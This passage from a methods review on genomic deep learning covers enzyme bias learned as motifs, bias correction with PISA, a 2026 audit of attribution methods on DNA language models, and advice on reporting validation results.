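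The evidence that composition affects HyenaDNA's log-likelihood is stronger than the evidence that position doesn't. Raising the share of A and T in the background from 30% to 80% changed the log-likelihood by 21 units, while moving the AT-rich element to the wrong place changed it by 0.46. The paper reports this as a 46-fold difference. But with 30 sequences per condition and standard deviations of about 4, the standard error of the smaller change is about 1 if the backgrounds were independent, so the ratio is very uncertain. HyenaDNA was trained on the human genome, so it is not surprising that it didn't learn the layout of bacterial promoters.

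The effect of an insertion also depended on background composition. Adding the compensating elements raised HyenaDNA's log-likelihood by 0.5 in backgrounds with 30% A and T, by 3.8 at 50%, and by 0.6 at 80%. The increase from 0.5 to 3.8 is a little over two standard errors. The same design suits sequence-to-function models, because measuring a motif's importance at several background compositions shows whether the effect is specific to one of them.

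### Experimental bias learned as a motif

A sequence-to-function model learns to predict the result of an experiment, so it also learns any sequence preferences of the experiment. ATAC-seq, for example, measures accessibility with the enzyme Tn5, which inserts into some sequences more readily than others. A network can learn this preference as a motif, although the preference is unrelated to gene regulation.

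Inserting a motif into random backgrounds will not reveal that it comes from enzyme bias, because such a motif does affect the prediction. *ChromBPNet* used this kind of insertion to study a model of enzyme bias. Each of Tn5's preferred patterns produced a distinct effect, and these effects were orders of magnitude stronger than those for DNase-I, the enzyme used in another accessibility experiment.

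McAnany and colleagues developed PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution) to show which output positions each base affects. Ordinary attribution gives base i one score for the whole output, whereas PISA computes P(i→j), the contribution of base i to the prediction at position j. On a heatmap with input positions on the horizontal axis and output positions on the vertical axis, a motif that opens chromatin appears as a vertical stripe, sometimes hundreds of positions long. Enzyme bias appears as a narrow diagonal band because it depends on the bases next to the cut. To measure the band, they averaged P(i→i+Δ) over all i for each distance Δ. In their uncorrected ATAC-seq model, this average peaked very strongly within 10 bases.

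To remove the bias, they trained one network on closed chromatin, where the data contain the enzyme's preference but little real accessibility. They then fixed its weights and trained a second network to predict what remained:

log P(experiment) = log P(bias) + log P(biology)

After this correction the peak disappeared.

They had no equivalent bias-only regions for MNase-seq, which uses an enzyme that digests the DNA between nucleosomes, so they compared the two ends of each DNA fragment, about 179 bases apart. A base that positions a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while enzyme bias should affect only the nearer end. If a base contributes 0.9 to the nearer end and 0.2 to the other, the estimated bias is the difference, 0.7.

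The correction changed which motifs TF-MoDISco recovered. It extracted many enzyme-related patterns from the bias network, especially transitions from AT-rich to GC-rich DNA. The uncorrected model yielded a mixture of enzyme patterns and biological motifs that was hard to separate, while the corrected model yielded recognisable motifs, including those of the yeast factors Abf1 and Reb1.

A narrow range of influence does not prove that a motif is an artefact, because Nanog's motif also acts only over about the width of the bound protein. Comparing experiments that use different enzymes can help identify artefacts, as can data from naked DNA, which has been stripped of its proteins. However, a correction based on naked DNA left more MNase bias in the yeast data than the two-end method did.

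### The 2026 audit of attribution methods

Zhou and colleagues presented their comparison of five attribution methods at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The three models were DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, and the methods were ISM, integrated gradients and three others:

- DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input.
- LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of a sequence.
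- The Categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the predictions at others.

They did not test filter windows, accumulated attention or hidden-state norms, so the audit cannot rank those methods.

Average rank correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.02 for integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian to 0.37 for ISM and LIME. Rank correlation over a whole sequence is a strict measure of agreement, because most bases have little effect and their order may be mostly noise. Agreement was better among the 20 highest-scoring positions. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the positions that both methods chose averaged 49% of those that either chose, or about 13 shared positions out of 20.

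The table sets the overlap between the highest-scoring stretch and the annotated binding site on Nucleotide Transformer v3 beside two figures that help to interpret it. The second column assumes that half of the sequences for each factor were bound:

| Factor | Bound sequences with an annotated site | Model accuracy | Median overlap with the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 83% | 95% | Above 0.5 |
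| GATA1 | 71% | 94% | 0.2–0.4 for four methods, near 0 for one |
| MAX | 53% | 89% | 0.2–0.4 |
| SP1 | 23% | 87% | Near 0 |
| TBP | 11% | 85% | Near 0 |

The CTCF result shows that attribution can find a long, distinctive motif. The SP1 and TBP results are harder to interpret because few of their bound sequences have an annotated site. If the test chromosome is typical, it contains only about 56 annotated sequences for SP1 and 77 for TBP. The annotations come from UniBind, a database that predicts sites by combining experimental peaks with PWMs. A stretch with high attribution could therefore fall on a real site that UniBind missed and still receive a score of zero.

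Low overlap also doesn't show whether the attribution or the model is at fault. Zhou and colleagues matched the negative sequences to the positives by chromosome and length, but do not mention matching GC content. A network could then recognise many SP1 sequences by their high GC content. An attribution that assigned its scores across GC-rich DNA would describe that network correctly and still miss the binding site.

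Zhou and colleagues' masking test has a different problem. They replaced bases with N, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the predicted probability as the masking progressed. A low average means that the attribution found bases the model depends on. For SP1 and TBP, the averages on Nucleotide Transformer v3 were close to 1 for every method, which they take as a sign that none of the methods reliably found the important features. But an average near 1 means that the model still predicted binding when almost the whole sequence was N. Masking in any order would then give a similar result, so the test cannot distinguish good attributions from bad ones here. Replacing the bases with random DNA and including a random masking order as a baseline would make the test more informative.

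In the survey of papers that accompanied the audit, nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate their interpretations, and only 2.8%, about 100 papers, used laboratory experiments. Most showed one to three successful examples. The language model's answers agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. The search also covered work on proteins and gene expression, so the percentages may differ for studies of DNA motifs.

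### What to disclose

It is most useful to report how many candidates entered and passed each test. For example, a method might return 40 patterns, of which 25 recur in at least four of five retrained networks. Of those 25, 14 lower the prediction when destroyed, and 9 of those 14 also raise it when inserted. Reporting only the nine would hide how often the method fails. The five that are necessary but not sufficient may depend on a partner motif, so they belong in a separate list.

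Other details to report are:

- The exact prediction tested, including the track, cell type, scale and any method of reducing a profile to one number.
- The results for untrained networks, shuffled motifs and replacements outside the motif, alongside those for the motif itself.
- The choice of replacement bases and backgrounds, and whether another choice changed the result.
- The distribution of effects over all test sequences, with an explanation of how any illustrated examples were chosen.
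- The checks for base composition and experimental bias, including any that the researchers did not run.

For laboratory tests, Zhou and colleagues recommend sampling targets across the whole range of scores, registering them in advance and reporting every outcome. Testing only the highest-scoring motifs would miss the method's failures.

McAnany and colleagues report a failure of this kind. They used their yeast model to design mutations that would move a nucleosome and tested three designs in living cells. One design had three mutations, two of which created an Abf1 motif, and the nucleosome moved as predicted. A second design also worked, but the third did not behave as predicted. With three designs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 9% to 99%.
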